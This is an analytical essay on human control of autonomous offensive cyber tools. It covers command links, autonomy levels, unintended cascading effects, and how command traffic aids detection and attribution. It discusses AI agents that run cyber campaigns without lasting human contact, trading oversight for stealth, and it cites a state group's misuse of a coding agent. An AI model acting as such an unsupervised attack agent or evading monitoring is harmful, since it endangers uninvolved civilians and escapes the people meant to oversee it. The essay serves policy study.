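# Human control of autonomous cyber tools, and the rule that more autonomy needs stronger safeguards

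## Cyber operations, command links and degrees of autonomy

An offensive cyber operation is unauthorised access to another party's computer systems to spy, disrupt or destroy. Some states run such operations routinely. The British National Cyber Force does so every day, according to its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. Its operations are covert, and it sometimes intends that its targets not realise a cyber operation caused their troubles, according to Digital Watch's *UK National Cyber Force outlines how it conducts responsible cyber operations*. People do part of the work at a keyboard, and software does the rest, often deep inside a foreign network. Some of that software can choose its next step without a person's approval.

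One view is that continuous human control is the most reliable way to prevent an autonomous cyber tool from causing unintended effects, meaning effects that fall outside the authorised operation or exceed it. Under such control, an operator can observe, redirect and stop the tool throughout the operation. This requires a command link for sending orders and receiving reports, and traffic on that link can help a defender detect the operation and identify who carried it out. A proposed rule is that tools with more autonomy should have stronger built-in conditions that suspend them until a person authorises them again, or shut them down permanently.

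### One operation, from authorisation to withdrawal

If a state wants to black out an enemy air-defence radar for two hours while its aircraft fly past, political leaders decide whether to do it, in this case the defence minister. Under the 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for cyberspace, the Secretary of Defense directs the department's cyberspace operations. The commander of Cyber Command prepares operations outside the department's networks and conducts them when ordered. The number of others who must agree has changed. A classified 2012 directive required several agencies to approve any significant operation, according to officials' accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service (2023). In 2018 the White House acknowledged that it had replaced this directive with another classified one. Lawyers are also involved. Lawfare reports that Sven Janssen,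 who commands Germany's military cyber operations centre, has said that his staff examine and document every planned measure and assess its legality.

The minister's approval sets limits on tools, targets and effects, and the commander and the planners look for a way in that stays within them. *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, part of a 2009 National Academies study of American cyberattack policy, says that a successful attack needs a vulnerability, access to it and a payload. It uses the example of a filing cabinet, where the vulnerability is a lock that an intruder can pick, access is a path to the cabinet, and the payload is whatever the intruder then does to the papers. In the invented case, a control computer runs the generating plant that powers the radar. That computer has no direct connection to the internet, but the utility has connected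 it to the office network, as utilities often do, so that managers can read live figures from the generators. The commander approves a route through the office, and an operator takes over a clerk's machine with a deceptive email.

The operator leaves software called an implant on that machine to carry out tasks. The implant starts with reconnaissance, mapping the network, finding the control computer and reporting which versions of which programs run on it. The commander must judge whether these reports are good enough to go ahead, and the National Academies found no objective, quantitative measure for that judgement. The operator can upgrade or replace the implant over the same channel as more information about the network comes in.

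When the aircraft are ready, the minister gives final approval, the commander passes it on and the operator sends the order. The implant makes the control computer cut the supply, which shuts down the radar. The attacker then has to confirm that the attack worked, because from a distance a disabled radar looks much like one that alert defenders have switched off themselves and can switch on again at once. The attacker may therefore plant separate sensor software beforehand to report the result.

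After two hours the operator orders the supply restored. The commander then decides whether the implant should delete itself or stay. An intelligence service may well want to keep the access for spying, and disputes over whether to exploit an enemy's network or shut it down are older than cyberattack. Espionage would have followed the same steps up to the payload, so a defender who finds the implant early may be unable to tell whether to expect spying or an attack.

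### The command link

The operator and the implant exchange orders and reports over a command link, which may be a direct connection, encrypted or open, to a machine that the operator controls. The operator may also hide the link inside packets that look like ordinary traffic, or leave a command in a web file or chat message for the implant to collect. The implant can send reports as web traffic or DNS queries, since networks do not usually block either.

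Continuous human control requires a command link, but a link is not enough, because commands can be delayed. If an implant collects its orders once a day, an operator who sees something going wrong in the morning may not be able to stop it until the next day. Delay can also be deliberate. In 2001 the Leaves worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step, synchronised the clocks of the computers it had infected so that they could execute commands together at a later time.

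Some tools have no command link, so operators cannot recall them after launch. The National Academies call such attacks "fire-and-forget" and associate them with large sets of targets, where the success or failure of any single attempt hardly matters. But a precise attack on one plant may need someone to adapt it when it meets an unexpected defence.

### Who approves what

Autonomy is the extent to which a tool chooses targets and actions without human approval of each one. It is usually graded by the operator's role while the tool runs. With a human in the loop, the implant in the generating plant finds a server, reports it and waits for the operator to approve the next move. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while the operator follows its reports and can intervene. At the highest level of autonomy, no one takes part during the run. The operator releases the implant with instructions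 to find the control computer and cut the power at two in the morning, and learns the outcome afterwards.

Research prototypes tend to be highly autonomous. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) graded 47 offensive systems built on AI agents and placed 39 at Level 3, on a scale that starts at Level 0 with systems that only make recommendations. The defensive systems in the survey were considerably more likely to keep a human checkpoint. Offensive agents often ran in sandboxes (closed test environments), so the figure reflects what researchers build and is weak evidence of what states deploy.

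Governments have mostly discussed human control in connection with physical weapons. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard compared the UN talks on autonomous weapons with those on cyber security and found almost no contact between them. "Meaningful human control", a central phrase in the weapons talks, had played no part in the cyber talks. The 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons explicitly excluded cyber systems. Vignard writes that, according to people familiar with the drafting, this was because the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy that was urgently needed for robotic weapons.

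### Automation and autonomy

A tool can run unsupervised without making any decisions. When a program erases a named disk at midnight, a person has already chosen the disk, the act and the hour. This is automation, the execution of a fixed script. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on defensive software, separates scripted agents, which carry out a predetermined sequence with no reasoning at run time, from planning agents, which build their own sequence from their goals and a model of the network's current state. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) makes a similar distinction for offensive tools. Older attack automation followed predefined workflows that people had to update by hand, whereas agents built on large language models (AI systems that generate text and code and can operate other programs) revise their actions as results come in. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*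 (2026) describes the older kind of tool as a "passive instrument" of the operator's intent.

The line between automated and autonomous tools is less clear than these definitions suggest. Vignard observes that defensive software already reacts to threats too fast for real-time human observation or control, and asks at what point an "automated" response would become an autonomous one. Speed cannot be the test, because a programmer may have specified a millisecond reaction in full. Vignard uses machine learning to distinguish automated weapons from those with significant autonomy in their decisions. That seems too narrow, because a planning agent that searches a network map for the shortest route to its target chooses its own actions, yet need not have learned anything. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues likewise treat autonomy in cyberspace as broader than AI agents, although AI agents now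 predominate in it. The useful test for human control is which choices a person made before the run and which were left to the tool.

By that test, a simple worm lies somewhere in between. Its author chooses the rule it follows, such as "try addresses at random", but not which machines it will reach.

The degree of autonomy can also differ between the parts of a single tool. The National Academies describe a scouting agent that penetrates a network, gathers information and then fetches the appropriate exploit (the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) from its controller before the next step of the attack. In the generating plant, such an agent could choose its own route from the clerk's machine to the control computer, but it could not cut the power until the operator sent the means to do so. By contrast, Edward Snowden alleged that MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme,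 could come to include an automatic counterstrike against the source of an attack, in which case the harmful act itself would have needed no approval.

An autonomous tool can cause harm as it spreads between systems, even if a person controls the step intended to do damage. Some worms have spread so fast that their traffic alone disrupted network equipment.

### Why effects in networks are hard to foresee

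Patients may die even if everything in the invented operation works. The National Academies use nearly the same case, in which a hospital, unknown to the attacker, draws its power from the plant that supplies the air-defence site. The attack's direct effect is on a computer. The blackouts at the radar and the hospital are both indirect effects, but the attacker wanted only the one at the radar. Indirect effects are also harder to reverse. Reloading the control computer's software may take minutes, but if the generator has overheated and destroyed itself in the meantime, the utility has to replace it.

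Shared software widens the problem because civilian and military users buy much of their technology from the same vendors, so a flaw that lets an attacker into a military machine may exist in many others. Programs also spread between civilian and military systems in both directions. The ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 infected unclassified systems of the US Department of Defense and even a few classified ones. Replacing common code with many different designs would limit such spread, but Vignard notes that systems would then have more trouble working together.

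A cyber attack can spread through connections the attacker does not know about. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which picked addresses at random, brought down the control network of an American utility that nobody had targeted. It had passed from a corporate network through a remote computer and a private connection into the control centre. In an example from the National Academies, damage to a computer at the NATO Defense College in Italy could spread to a US Air Force laboratory in New York State, and whether it did might depend on the setting of a single switch. Planners of an air strike can work with a lethal radius, but software has no good equivalent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to evaluate cascading effects with particular care because military, corporate and private activity overlap on the same networks. Reinhold and Reuter (2022), in *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*,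 expect such chain effects to matter more as computers control more physical devices and connect to one another.

The attacker also has incomplete knowledge of the target itself. A precise attack may require the processor model, the history of security patches, the names of the people who run the system, and even the telephone number of its help desk. Satellite photographs show none of this, and it goes out of date without warning. An administrator can close an access point with a few keystrokes. A backup computer may be missing from the intelligence reports, or a connection may be down on the day of the attack because someone changed the maintenance schedule a week earlier. The implant cannot always fill these gaps, since software often cannot determine even where its host computer is.

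Mistakes in the tool add to these problems. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and would have spread faster without a defect in its random number generator. The Morris worm of 1988 is the classic case of a program whose author did not foresee its consequences. Two programs can also interact harmfully even when each works as its author intended. Vignard describes how two booksellers' automatic pricing rules reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally sold for less than $40 cost more than $23 million, and warns that military systems could escalate in the same way before anyone had time to intervene.

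According to the National Academies, the claim that the effects of cyberattack are impossible to predict is "far overstated", because analysts who study a worm afterwards sometimes conclude that whoever released it could have estimated the number of susceptible machines fairly accurately. But that number would be of limited use to the planners in the invented case, because they could know to within a few per cent how many computers a tool would reach and still not know that one of them keeps a hospital running.

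## How continuous human control prevents unintended effects, and where it fails

An operator who follows the attack on the generating plant as it happens might still protect the hospital. If the operator learns that the hospital has lost power, a single order can restore the supply within minutes. A tool following a fixed plan would keep the power off for the full two hours, because its designers knew no more about the hospital than the planners did. Continuous human control allows such corrections through a repeated cycle in which the tool sends a report, the operator interprets it, decides what to do and sends an order, and the tool carries it out.

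### The control cycle

*Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines control as executing, monitoring and correcting an operation so that it follows the commander's intent. Command is expressing that intent and using authority. In the invented case, the minister's decision to black out the radar for two hours is command, and everything the operator does to keep the implant within that decision is control.

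A report can show that the tool is in the wrong place. If the implant misidentifies a payroll server as the control computer, the list of programs running there will reveal the mistake before the implant does any damage. But the report contains only what the designers programmed the implant to collect. The hospital buys electricity from the plant but has no computer on the utility's network, so even an implant that recorded everything within reach would send nothing about it. Reports may also be false. The Stuxnet worm showed staff at an Iranian plant normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. A defender who discovered an implant could deceive its operator in much the same way.

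When the report arrives, the operator compares it with what the plan predicted. A person may notice a meaningful detail that no designer thought to check for, such as a machine whose name includes the word "ward". Interpretation fails when the same report fits several explanations, as with the radar that may be disabled or just switched off. Salmond and colleagues note that poor feedback about an attack's results makes it hard for a commander to control what follows. Similarly, the National Cyber Force finds it relatively easy to measure whether a piece of technology has stopped working, but harder to measure how this affects the adversary's ability to achieve its aims.

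The decision that follows can prevent an action that is technically correct but no longer wanted. If the aircraft have turned back, there is no reason to black out the radar. This step fails if the operator lacks the authority to change the plan and cannot quickly find someone who has it. It can also fail because the order itself is a mistake. According to Salmond and colleagues, even small changes by teams defending a network can interrupt critical services or destroy data beyond recovery. Attackers usually know the network less well than its defenders do, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to make fewer mistakes.

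Finally, the tool has to receive the order and be able to carry it out. Flame, an espionage tool that researchers identified in 2012, could receive a module that wiped it from an infected machine. An operator whose tool lacks such a function cannot add it once the link has failed, which may happen because the infected computer is switched off or an administrator has blocked the tool's outbound connection. Even stopping the tool promptly may not help, since that will not repair a generator that has already burned out.

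All four steps must work for a correction to succeed. If each worked 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, the whole cycle would work about 81% of the time. Repeating the cycle gives the operator another chance to catch a mistake only if the cause of the first failure has gone away. For example, a hospital missing from one report will probably be missing from the next.

### The argument for continuous control

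The argument for continuous human control depends on people noticing what designers did not foresee, and on their being able to weigh the context of an action and stop a tool in time. Designers write a tool's rules before it enters the target network, but an operator can respond to what the tool finds there and to events outside the network.

It is hard to find anyone who argues that continuous control is the most reliable protection against unintended effects. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to this view. It classifies the controls used in malicious software since 1982. Under active control, an outside decision-maker directs the tool with commands or new code. Under passive control, the tool acts on conditions it detects, such as the date or the attached hardware. Hybrid control combines the two, as when a tool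 checks a machine's configuration to determine whether to contact its controller.

Raymond and colleagues suggest using "only active control measures" to activate a payload, so that it doesn't run on the wrong system. This is weaker than the strong claim because they list the measure alongside detailed reconnaissance and triggers matched to the target's configuration, without ranking them, and because it covers only the payload. A tool could spread unsupervised for weeks and still comply.

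In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) want an operator to be able to stop a worm "at all times". They also want checks in the worm itself, so that it has clear limits on where it can go and examines its surroundings before it acts. They consider a smarter worm safer in almost all cases.

The National Cyber Force sets a weaker standard, that its capabilities be "predictable and controllable", with risks proportionate to the result it needs. Its three principles are that operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountable operations comply with domestic and international law and with national values. Precise operations are timed and aimed using a deep understanding of the target's environment. Calibrating an operation means assessing its impact in the wider context, including the risk of escalation, and responding as conditions change. The force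 says it reconnoitres the target environment before and during an operation, that proposals pass through several approval stages, and that it is clear who must sign off at any point.

A tool could be predictable and controllable without an operator watching it throughout its run. For example, a program that erases one named disk at midnight could be predictable, and it could also be controllable if somebody could cancel it beforehand. The National Cyber Force does not publish a technical test for "predictable" or "controllable" and keeps most of its operational framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much supervision its tools receive.

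Supporting the strong claim would also require evidence that human supervision fails less often than thorough testing or built-in limits, but states rarely publish the failures of their cyber operations.

### What operators can notice

The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, widely blamed on North Korea, offers some evidence that human involvement limits unintended effects. The attackers spent months exploring the company's network and chose for themselves which systems to enter, and the damage did not spread significantly beyond the company. Yet a worm destroyed the disks in the final stage. People had limited the attack mainly by studying and selecting the target beforehand, rather than by noticing and correcting faults while the worm ran.

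Salmond and colleagues give three reasons why operators struggle to notice such faults. Networks have great variety, with so many parts and connections that describing their state takes an enormous amount of information. They are malleable, meaning a small change to software can alter how a whole system behaves. They also have high velocity, because information moves and machines process it faster than people can follow. Salmond and colleagues write that operators lack the "cognitive bandwidth" to comprehend all this, and that machines can summarise it only within a very limited scope.

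The paper illustrates the problem with an almost endless fabric of connected switches. A person can see a few of the switches and change fewer still. Flipping one may set off millions of changes before anything happens to the intended target, while other people keep flipping switches too. An operator who sees an unexpected result may be unable to tell whether the tool caused it.

Salmond and colleagues generally recommend matching the operator's capacity to the complexity of the environment. Commanders can increase their own capacity with better models, tools and staff, or narrow the operation so that they have less to understand. Dashboards already help, as does MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. But Salmond and colleagues judge that networks are still more obscure than understandable, and say that researchers have worked less on helping commanders act on networks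 than on helping them understand networks. Their paper is conceptual, includes no trials of operators at work, and leaves detailed solutions to future research.

Even a better display must leave out most of a network to make it understandable, and its designers choose in advance what to omit. If they assume that a power plant's customers do not matter, the operator will not see that a hospital depends on the plant. Operators who rely on such a display see mostly what its designers expected to matter, which weakens the argument's first assumption, that people notice what designers did not foresee.

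### Judgement and habitual approval

People's clearest advantage is in weighing context. The operator or commander may know that ceasefire talks began an hour ago, or that the city's hospitals are full after a bombardment. A fixed script cannot use either fact. An AI agent might use both if someone supplied them, but how much risk to civilians a state should accept is a political and legal decision as well as a calculation.

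This advantage depends on the operator having time to think. Suppose one operator supervises 20 implants, and each sends an approval request every five minutes. That makes 240 requests an hour, or 15 seconds for each one, with no allowance for breaks or for reading the reports. If the first 200 requests are harmless, the operator has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful. The approvals may therefore prevent very little, even though a person formally approves every action.

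People tend to monitor a system less closely when it usually works, which automation research calls "automation-induced complacency". JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air and space power, treats this as a problem of supervisory control. A related problem is automation bias, in which an operator trusts the machine's result over their own judgement. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* asks whether the people supposedly in the loop are doing anything at all. The question is fair, but this is an opinion article and does not establish how often approval becomes an empty routine.

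JAPCC recommends that a system which starts to malfunction should warn the operator clearly and reduce its own automation. This guards against a tool that keeps taking wrong actions without warning. But it also returns work to the operator when the situation is most confusing, and an operator managing 20 implants may receive several warnings at once.

Under hybrid control, the implant could check for itself that it had reached the right model of control computer and contact the operator only if the details matched. The operator might then face three serious requests in a night instead of thousands of trivial ones. But if the check were faulty, the implant might never contact the operator about the machine that mattered. Adams and colleagues recommend reviewing logs of operators' behaviour after an operation. These logs could at least show supervisors that someone had been approving requests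 every two seconds.

### Stopping in time

Even an alert operator with good information can stop a tool too late. Suppose a tool checks for orders every 60 minutes, and the operator sends a stop order at a random moment between two checks. The tool receives the order 30 minutes later on average and 60 minutes later at worst. If a fault starts on one machine and the number of affected machines doubles every 10 minutes, it reaches 8 machines after 30 minutes and 64 after 60.

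Using the average wait to estimate the risk understates it. The average wait corresponds to 8 affected machines, but the average number affected across all possible waits from 0 to 60 minutes is about 15, because late orders add far more machines than early ones save.

These figures also depend on the operator learning of the fault immediately. If the tool sends its reports at the same hourly contact, the operator learns of the fault at the next contact, and the tool receives the order in response an hour later. The average delay is then 90 minutes, and the longest is 120. The fault reaches 512 machines in 90 minutes and 4,096 in 120. These delays are correct only if the operator decides within the hour and every copy of the tool collects the order at the same moment.

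More frequent contact helps with a fault of this speed, though it also gives defenders more traffic to detect. With a check every minute, the fault would grow by only about 7 per cent during the longest wait for an order. Slammer spread much faster, with the number of infected machines doubling about every 8.5 seconds early in its 2003 outbreak. At that rate, the number could grow more than 130-fold in one minute. To keep such a worm to 8 machines, operators would have about 25 seconds to receive the report, interpret it, decide what to do and deliver the order. Slammer had no command link, but an hourly or even a minute-by-minute link would have made little difference.

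Salmond and colleagues conclude that machines will have to make at least the lowest-level decisions in operations that run at such speeds. The Cipher Brief argues that when only one side operates at machine speed, human review can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage. These arguments are strongest for self-spreading tools and for defenders responding to an attack already under way, and weaker for an operation like the one against the plant. Salmond and colleagues point out that attackers who need a lasting presence in a network may spend months or years on reconnaissance and preparation. During that time, leaving an implant to wait overnight for approval usually harms nobody. A commander can require approval of every step in those months, but the final blackout will still unfold too fast for much correction.

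Some targets rule out continuous control. The centrifuge complex at Natanz in Iran had no internet connection, so Stuxnet had to work largely on its own once inside. Its controllers released several versions as they learned more about the plant, but they had no dependable way to stop a copy already running there. A state that insisted on continuous control would have to find another way to communicate with the tool or leave such a target alone.

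### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

Operators do not always use the control they have. Adams and colleagues compare two espionage campaigns in which state operators gained access to far more networks than they could have needed.

In the first operation, Russian operators inserted a backdoor, a hidden means of entry, into a product of the software company SolarWinds, which gave them access to thousands of organisations. They disabled almost all of the backdoors without using them and sent a second backdoor to only a few selected targets. In the second operation, operators whom the White House later identified as working for the Chinese government exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email servers. They planted backdoors on any vulnerable server they could find, roughly ten times as many as in the SolarWinds operation. These backdoors had fixed, easily guessed passwords,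 which left tens of thousands of networks exposed to ransomware gangs.

The comparison shows that people can narrow an operation after it has spread too widely. It also shows that an operator's means of controlling a tool is insecure and dangerous if others, including criminals, can use it. The Exchange operators could enter the servers they had compromised, but so could anyone who guessed the password.

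The two cases are much weaker evidence about continuous supervision. People directed both campaigns but made different choices. The Russian operators could have disabled the unwanted backdoors without watching any of them closely. They may have done this out of concern for the victims, but leaving fewer backdoors active also reduces the chance of discovery. Even after a backdoor was disabled, the victim still had to find out whether anyone had used it. Adams and colleagues call the SolarWinds operation only "somewhat responsible", and caution that a single misfire does not prove a state group irresponsible.

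### Control that varies with context

A rival view in legal and ethical writing on autonomous cyber tools is that the degree of human control should depend on where and how a state uses the tool. A commander might leave more to a tool that looks for one distinctive machine on an isolated network. A person would stay closely involved when the tool is used on the internet, where civilian and military users share many systems. People would also set the permitted level of damage in advance, and operators would learn enough about how the tool reaches its results to question them.

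This approach does not require an unbroken command link where none can exist, and it lets commanders save their attention for the decisions that need it. Its weakness is that someone must classify the setting before the operation begins. With outdated intelligence, the planners of the plant attack might have wrongly judged the utility's network simple and isolated enough for a highly autonomous tool because they didn't know about the office connection.

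Research on military command also supports varying the form of control, but for different reasons. Salmond and colleagues draw on a model by Alberts and Hayes in which the suitable form of control depends on how fast a situation changes, how well people understand it, and whether they can get the information they need. Central direction suits a stable situation but becomes an obstacle when the situation changes quickly.

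These two approaches conflict in a crowded civilian network that is changing fast. The legal and ethical argument is for more human involvement there, because a mistake could harm many people who have nothing to do with the conflict. But according to the command model, decisions from a central authority will arrive too late. Salmond and colleagues suggest dividing the work among software agents, each with authority over a limited part of the network. Commanders would express their intentions and the limits of that authority in machine-readable form, and the agents would plan, act and monitor within those limits. People would then exercise much of their control by setting these limits before the run.

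How well such limits work depends on what the commander knows. A rule confining the implant to the utility's own computers would keep it out of every other network, but the hospital would still lose power. If nobody can foresee the effects well enough to set sensible limits, and nobody could intervene quickly enough to correct them, the commander can choose a less autonomous tool or call off the attack. The legal duty to take precautions may require one or the other.

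## How a command link exposes an operation to detection and attribution

A less autonomous tool has to communicate more, which gives defenders more chances to notice it. An implant on the utility clerk's machine that checks for orders every hour makes 24 contacts a day, and one that checks every minute makes 1,440.

Suppose each contact has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attracting attention, a figure invented for illustration. After 30 days, the chance that the defenders have noticed at least one contact is about 7 per cent if the tool checks in every hour and about 99 per cent if it checks in every minute. Real contacts are not independent, because an analyst who has dismissed an address as harmless will probably dismiss it again the next day. However, many organisations keep logs of network traffic, so a single discovery can expose months of earlier contacts.

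### What defenders can see

People use the internet unevenly. An office clerk may open 40 web pages before lunch and none on Sunday. An implant that contacts the same address every hour, day and night, produces a pattern that defenders can find even if they cannot read the messages. Legitimate software also makes regular contacts when it checks for updates, so a search for regular contacts alone would produce too many false alarms. Analysts can narrow the search by looking at which program opened the connection and how many other machines contact the same address. If 800 office computers all contact an antivirus company, but only the clerk's computer contacts a server set up last month, that computer is worth investigating.

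Investigators can link intrusions that share a command server. An operator who controls implants in ten companies through one server saves time and money, but the first company to find the server can pass its address to the other nine, which can then search their own logs. *APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant, gives a well-known example. It describes a group that Mandiant had seen break into 141 organisations since 2006. Over two years, Mandiant counted at least 937 of the group's command servers on 849 internet addresses.

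Operators' habits can reveal more than the servers do. Mandiant also observed 1,905 remote logins by the group's operators to the machines they used for attacks. More than 97 per cent came from IP addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant concluded that the group was probably Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army. Working hours can be just as informative. *Hunting Russian Intelligence "Snake" Malware*, a 2023 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, describes an espionage implant that they had found in more than 50 countries. Activity rose between about 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. Moscow time, which matched the working day at an office of Russia's Federal Security Service in Ryazan.

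Neither case shows that a command link leads to quick discovery. The group Mandiant studied kept its access to victims' networks for an average of 356 days, despite using hundreds of servers and making little effort to vary its habits. That average covers only the victims Mandiant knew about, and others may never have noticed the intrusion.

A command link can also give defenders a way into the operation. *Active Cyber Defense* (Herpig, 2023) describes how Germany's federal criminal police, in Operation Ladybird, removed the Emotet malware from computers around the world by using its criminal operators' existing access. A defender who captures the link an operator uses to correct a tool may be able to remove the tool from every victim at once.

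### Detection, technical attribution and public blame

Detection is the discovery that an intrusion has taken place. Technical attribution connects the intrusion to a machine, a series of other intrusions, a person or an organisation. Public blame is a decision to name the party thought responsible. (Attribution in the law of state responsibility, which assigns conduct to a state, has its own tests.)

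Technical attribution can succeed at one of these levels and fail at the next. Investigators can often trace even a server that its owner has tried to hide. Levine estimates in *How Secure is Tor?* that for about $80,000 a month, an investigator could run enough relays in Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a hidden server's address within a month. But the server may be a rented machine or another victim's computer. If investigators identify the person using it, they still have to find out who gave the orders. Security researchers have seen members of APT41, a contractor group affiliated with the Chinese state, attack video game companies for personal profit. The same people, with the same habits, could therefore be behind either a government operation or a private crime.

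Detection often happens without attribution. Slammer was obvious to network administrators around the world within minutes, yet nobody has publicly identified its author.

A third party may also know who is responsible for an operation before the victim detects it. Herpig gives the example of Russian operators who steal data from a German government agency and store it on computers in France. French agencies might find and collect the data for their own purposes. They could then know about the theft, and perhaps who committed it, while the German agency still believed its network was secure.

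A government that knows who attacked it may say nothing, because an accusation could reveal its sources, end its chance to watch the intruders or damage negotiations. Governments and companies may also name an attacker at different times. The US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 in May 2014, 15 months after Mandiant named the unit.

A government can also publicly blame an adversary without sound attribution, or even when there was no intrusion. If the generator in the invented case burned out from wear during a military crisis, ministers might accuse the enemy before engineers had examined it. Herpig warns about false flags, operations in which the attacker plants evidence pointing to someone else, and notes that an assessment may have to change when investigators discover one.

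A command link mainly increases the risk of detection and technical attribution. An operator who is detected usually loses access to the network and perhaps the use of the tool elsewhere. Technical attribution can help defenders find the operator's other intrusions. Public blame can bring sanctions or retaliation, but governments and companies decide whether to assign it, and they may have their own reasons for doing so or staying silent.

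### The argument for taking people out

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* is based on a March 2026 report about highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. These are AI systems that could run a whole campaign as well as a team of experienced hackers could with several months and at least a million dollars. People could still direct and support such an agent, for example by setting up its servers beforehand or restoring it after defenders shut it down. According to the March report, relying on people for this work increases the risk of attribution, so operators may prefer more autonomy even when they want to direct the operation.

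The argument is plausible because each human action can leave its own evidence. Renting a server can leave a payment record, and logging in to repair it can reveal when and where the operator works. If Snake had run without human operators, its activity might not have followed the working day in Ryazan. According to the report, operators will likely leave many of these agents without lasting contact, giving up oversight in exchange for stealth and deniability. The report proposes built-in monitoring and kill switches to make up for some of the lost oversight.

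An implant that makes decisions locally would contain a small AI model that could interpret a goal, adapt to the machines it found, keep working if the link failed and choose what to send back. Just Security compares these implants to analysts working inside the target, who pass on the most valuable intelligence instead of risking exposure by copying many large files. An implant that read 200 gigabytes of documents and sent back 20 megabytes would reduce the outgoing data by a factor of 10,000. Just Security adds that Google's threat researchers have already found early versions of AI-powered malware in use.

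However, replacing the person with an AI model does not necessarily remove the link. The March report puts the files of a large, freely available model at roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, which makes them hard to hide inside a victim's network. The operator would probably keep the model on outside servers and leave only a small implant in the network. The implant would have to contact the model much as an ordinary one contacts a person, and might do so more often, since the model could request new information every few seconds. Investigators would no longer have a person's working hours and keyboard settings as evidence, but they would still have the traffic.

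A small model on the compromised machine could do without most of this traffic, but defenders could find its files or notice its use of processing power. The report lists a compressed model of about 3.8 gigabytes, more than 7,000 times the size of Stuxnet. Many industrial control systems cannot run even a model of this size, and defenders may capture one that an attacker leaves on a target. Given these limits, the report concludes that such implants may be less useful in practice than in theory. In the invented case, they would be most practical on the office network and least practical on the control computer, where a mistake would do the most damage.

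### What identifies an operator without a link

Some of the best evidence about an attacker is in the tool itself. Stuxnet had to work at Natanz without a dependable command link, but researchers still connected it with the espionage tools Duqu and Flame because the three shared code. Snake's operators helped analysts by carelessly leaving function names and developers' comments in the program in some apparently rushed deployments.

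An operation's choice of victims is harder to disguise than its code. A tool that damages only one type of centrifuge at an Iranian nuclear plant directs suspicion at the few states that wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme and could have built it. An AI agent might write different code for every target, as the March report predicts, which would make its intrusions harder to connect. But it could not attack different targets without changing the purpose of the operation.

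Code and the choice of victim are also uncertain evidence of who ran an operation. Criminals and state groups have both misused Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network security, so finding it on a machine reveals little about who put it there. Several states may also have a motive to attack the same victim. Evidence from a command link can settle such doubts, so an operator who removes the link may make confident attribution harder even if the list of suspects stays short.

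An unsupervised tool may be easier to detect. A person may notice that a database is suspiciously unprotected and leave it alone, while an agent may keep exploring. The March report cites a test in which autonomous attackers built on language models spent about 90 per cent of their commands on decoys that defenders had planted. The test shows that AI agents can be conspicuous, but it did not compare the same agents with and without a human supervisor, and newer models may be harder to fool. Spreading beyond the target can also make a tool easier to find. Stuxnet infected non-target computers in several countries, which gave researchers many more places to find it.

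Automation can also expose an operation to the company that provides the AI model. In 2025, operators used Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a campaign against about 30 targets. Just Security notes that they risked exposure by doing so. The model ran on Anthropic's systems, where the company could monitor its use. Anthropic discovered the campaign and assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it.

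An attacker who runs a model without a model provider avoids being observed by one but needs many processors, and renting them can leave records with cloud and payment companies. The AI security research company Irregular suggests that defenders look for characteristic patterns in an agent's actions, such as how it combines tools, what it tries after a failure and how it checks that it has gained access. The March report describes recognising such agents reliably as an open research problem, so defenders cannot depend on these signs yet.

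The report's claim is therefore convincing about the evidence that people leave through logins, payments and working hours, but much less convincing about the total risk. A quiet tool made for one known machine may well be less likely to be exposed without a command link. A tool that has to explore an unfamiliar network, or that spreads by itself, could add more risk of exposure through its conspicuous behaviour than it removes by having no link.

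### Why an operator may choose too little control

Even if removing the command link reduces the risk of exposure, the operator's gain may be much smaller than the extra harm to other people. In an invented example, defenders have a 30 per cent chance of detecting an operation that uses a command link, and the chance of unintended harm is 1 per cent. Without the link, the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent and the chance of harm rises to 5 per cent. Detection causes the operator a loss of 10 units. Unintended harm causes a total loss of 500 units, of which the operator bears 5 per cent, or 25 units.

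| Expected cost | With a link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30% × 10 = 3 | 10% × 10 = 1 |
| Operator's share of unintended harm | 1% × 25 = 0.25 | 5% × 25 = 1.25 |
| **Total for the operator** | **3.25** | **2.25** |
| All unintended harm | 1% × 500 = 5 | 5% × 500 = 25 |
| **Total for everyone** | **8** | **26** |

Removing the link saves the operator 2 units of expected loss from detection but adds 20 units of expected harm, 19 of which fall on other people. The operator therefore gains 1 unit overall, while the total expected loss more than triples. Economists call such harm to others an externality. In the invented attack, most of it would fall on the hospital's patients, who have no say in how the commander controls the implant.

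A careful and well-informed operator would make the same choice, so better training or a better display would not change it, but bearing a larger share of the harm would. At 10 per cent, the operator's expected cost is 3.5 units with or without the link, and above that, keeping the link has the lower expected cost. Operating without the link might also reduce the operator's share, because victims cannot demand compensation from an attacker they cannot identify. If the share dropped to 2 per cent without the link, the operator's expected cost without it would be only 1.5 units, and the operator would be more tempted to do without it.

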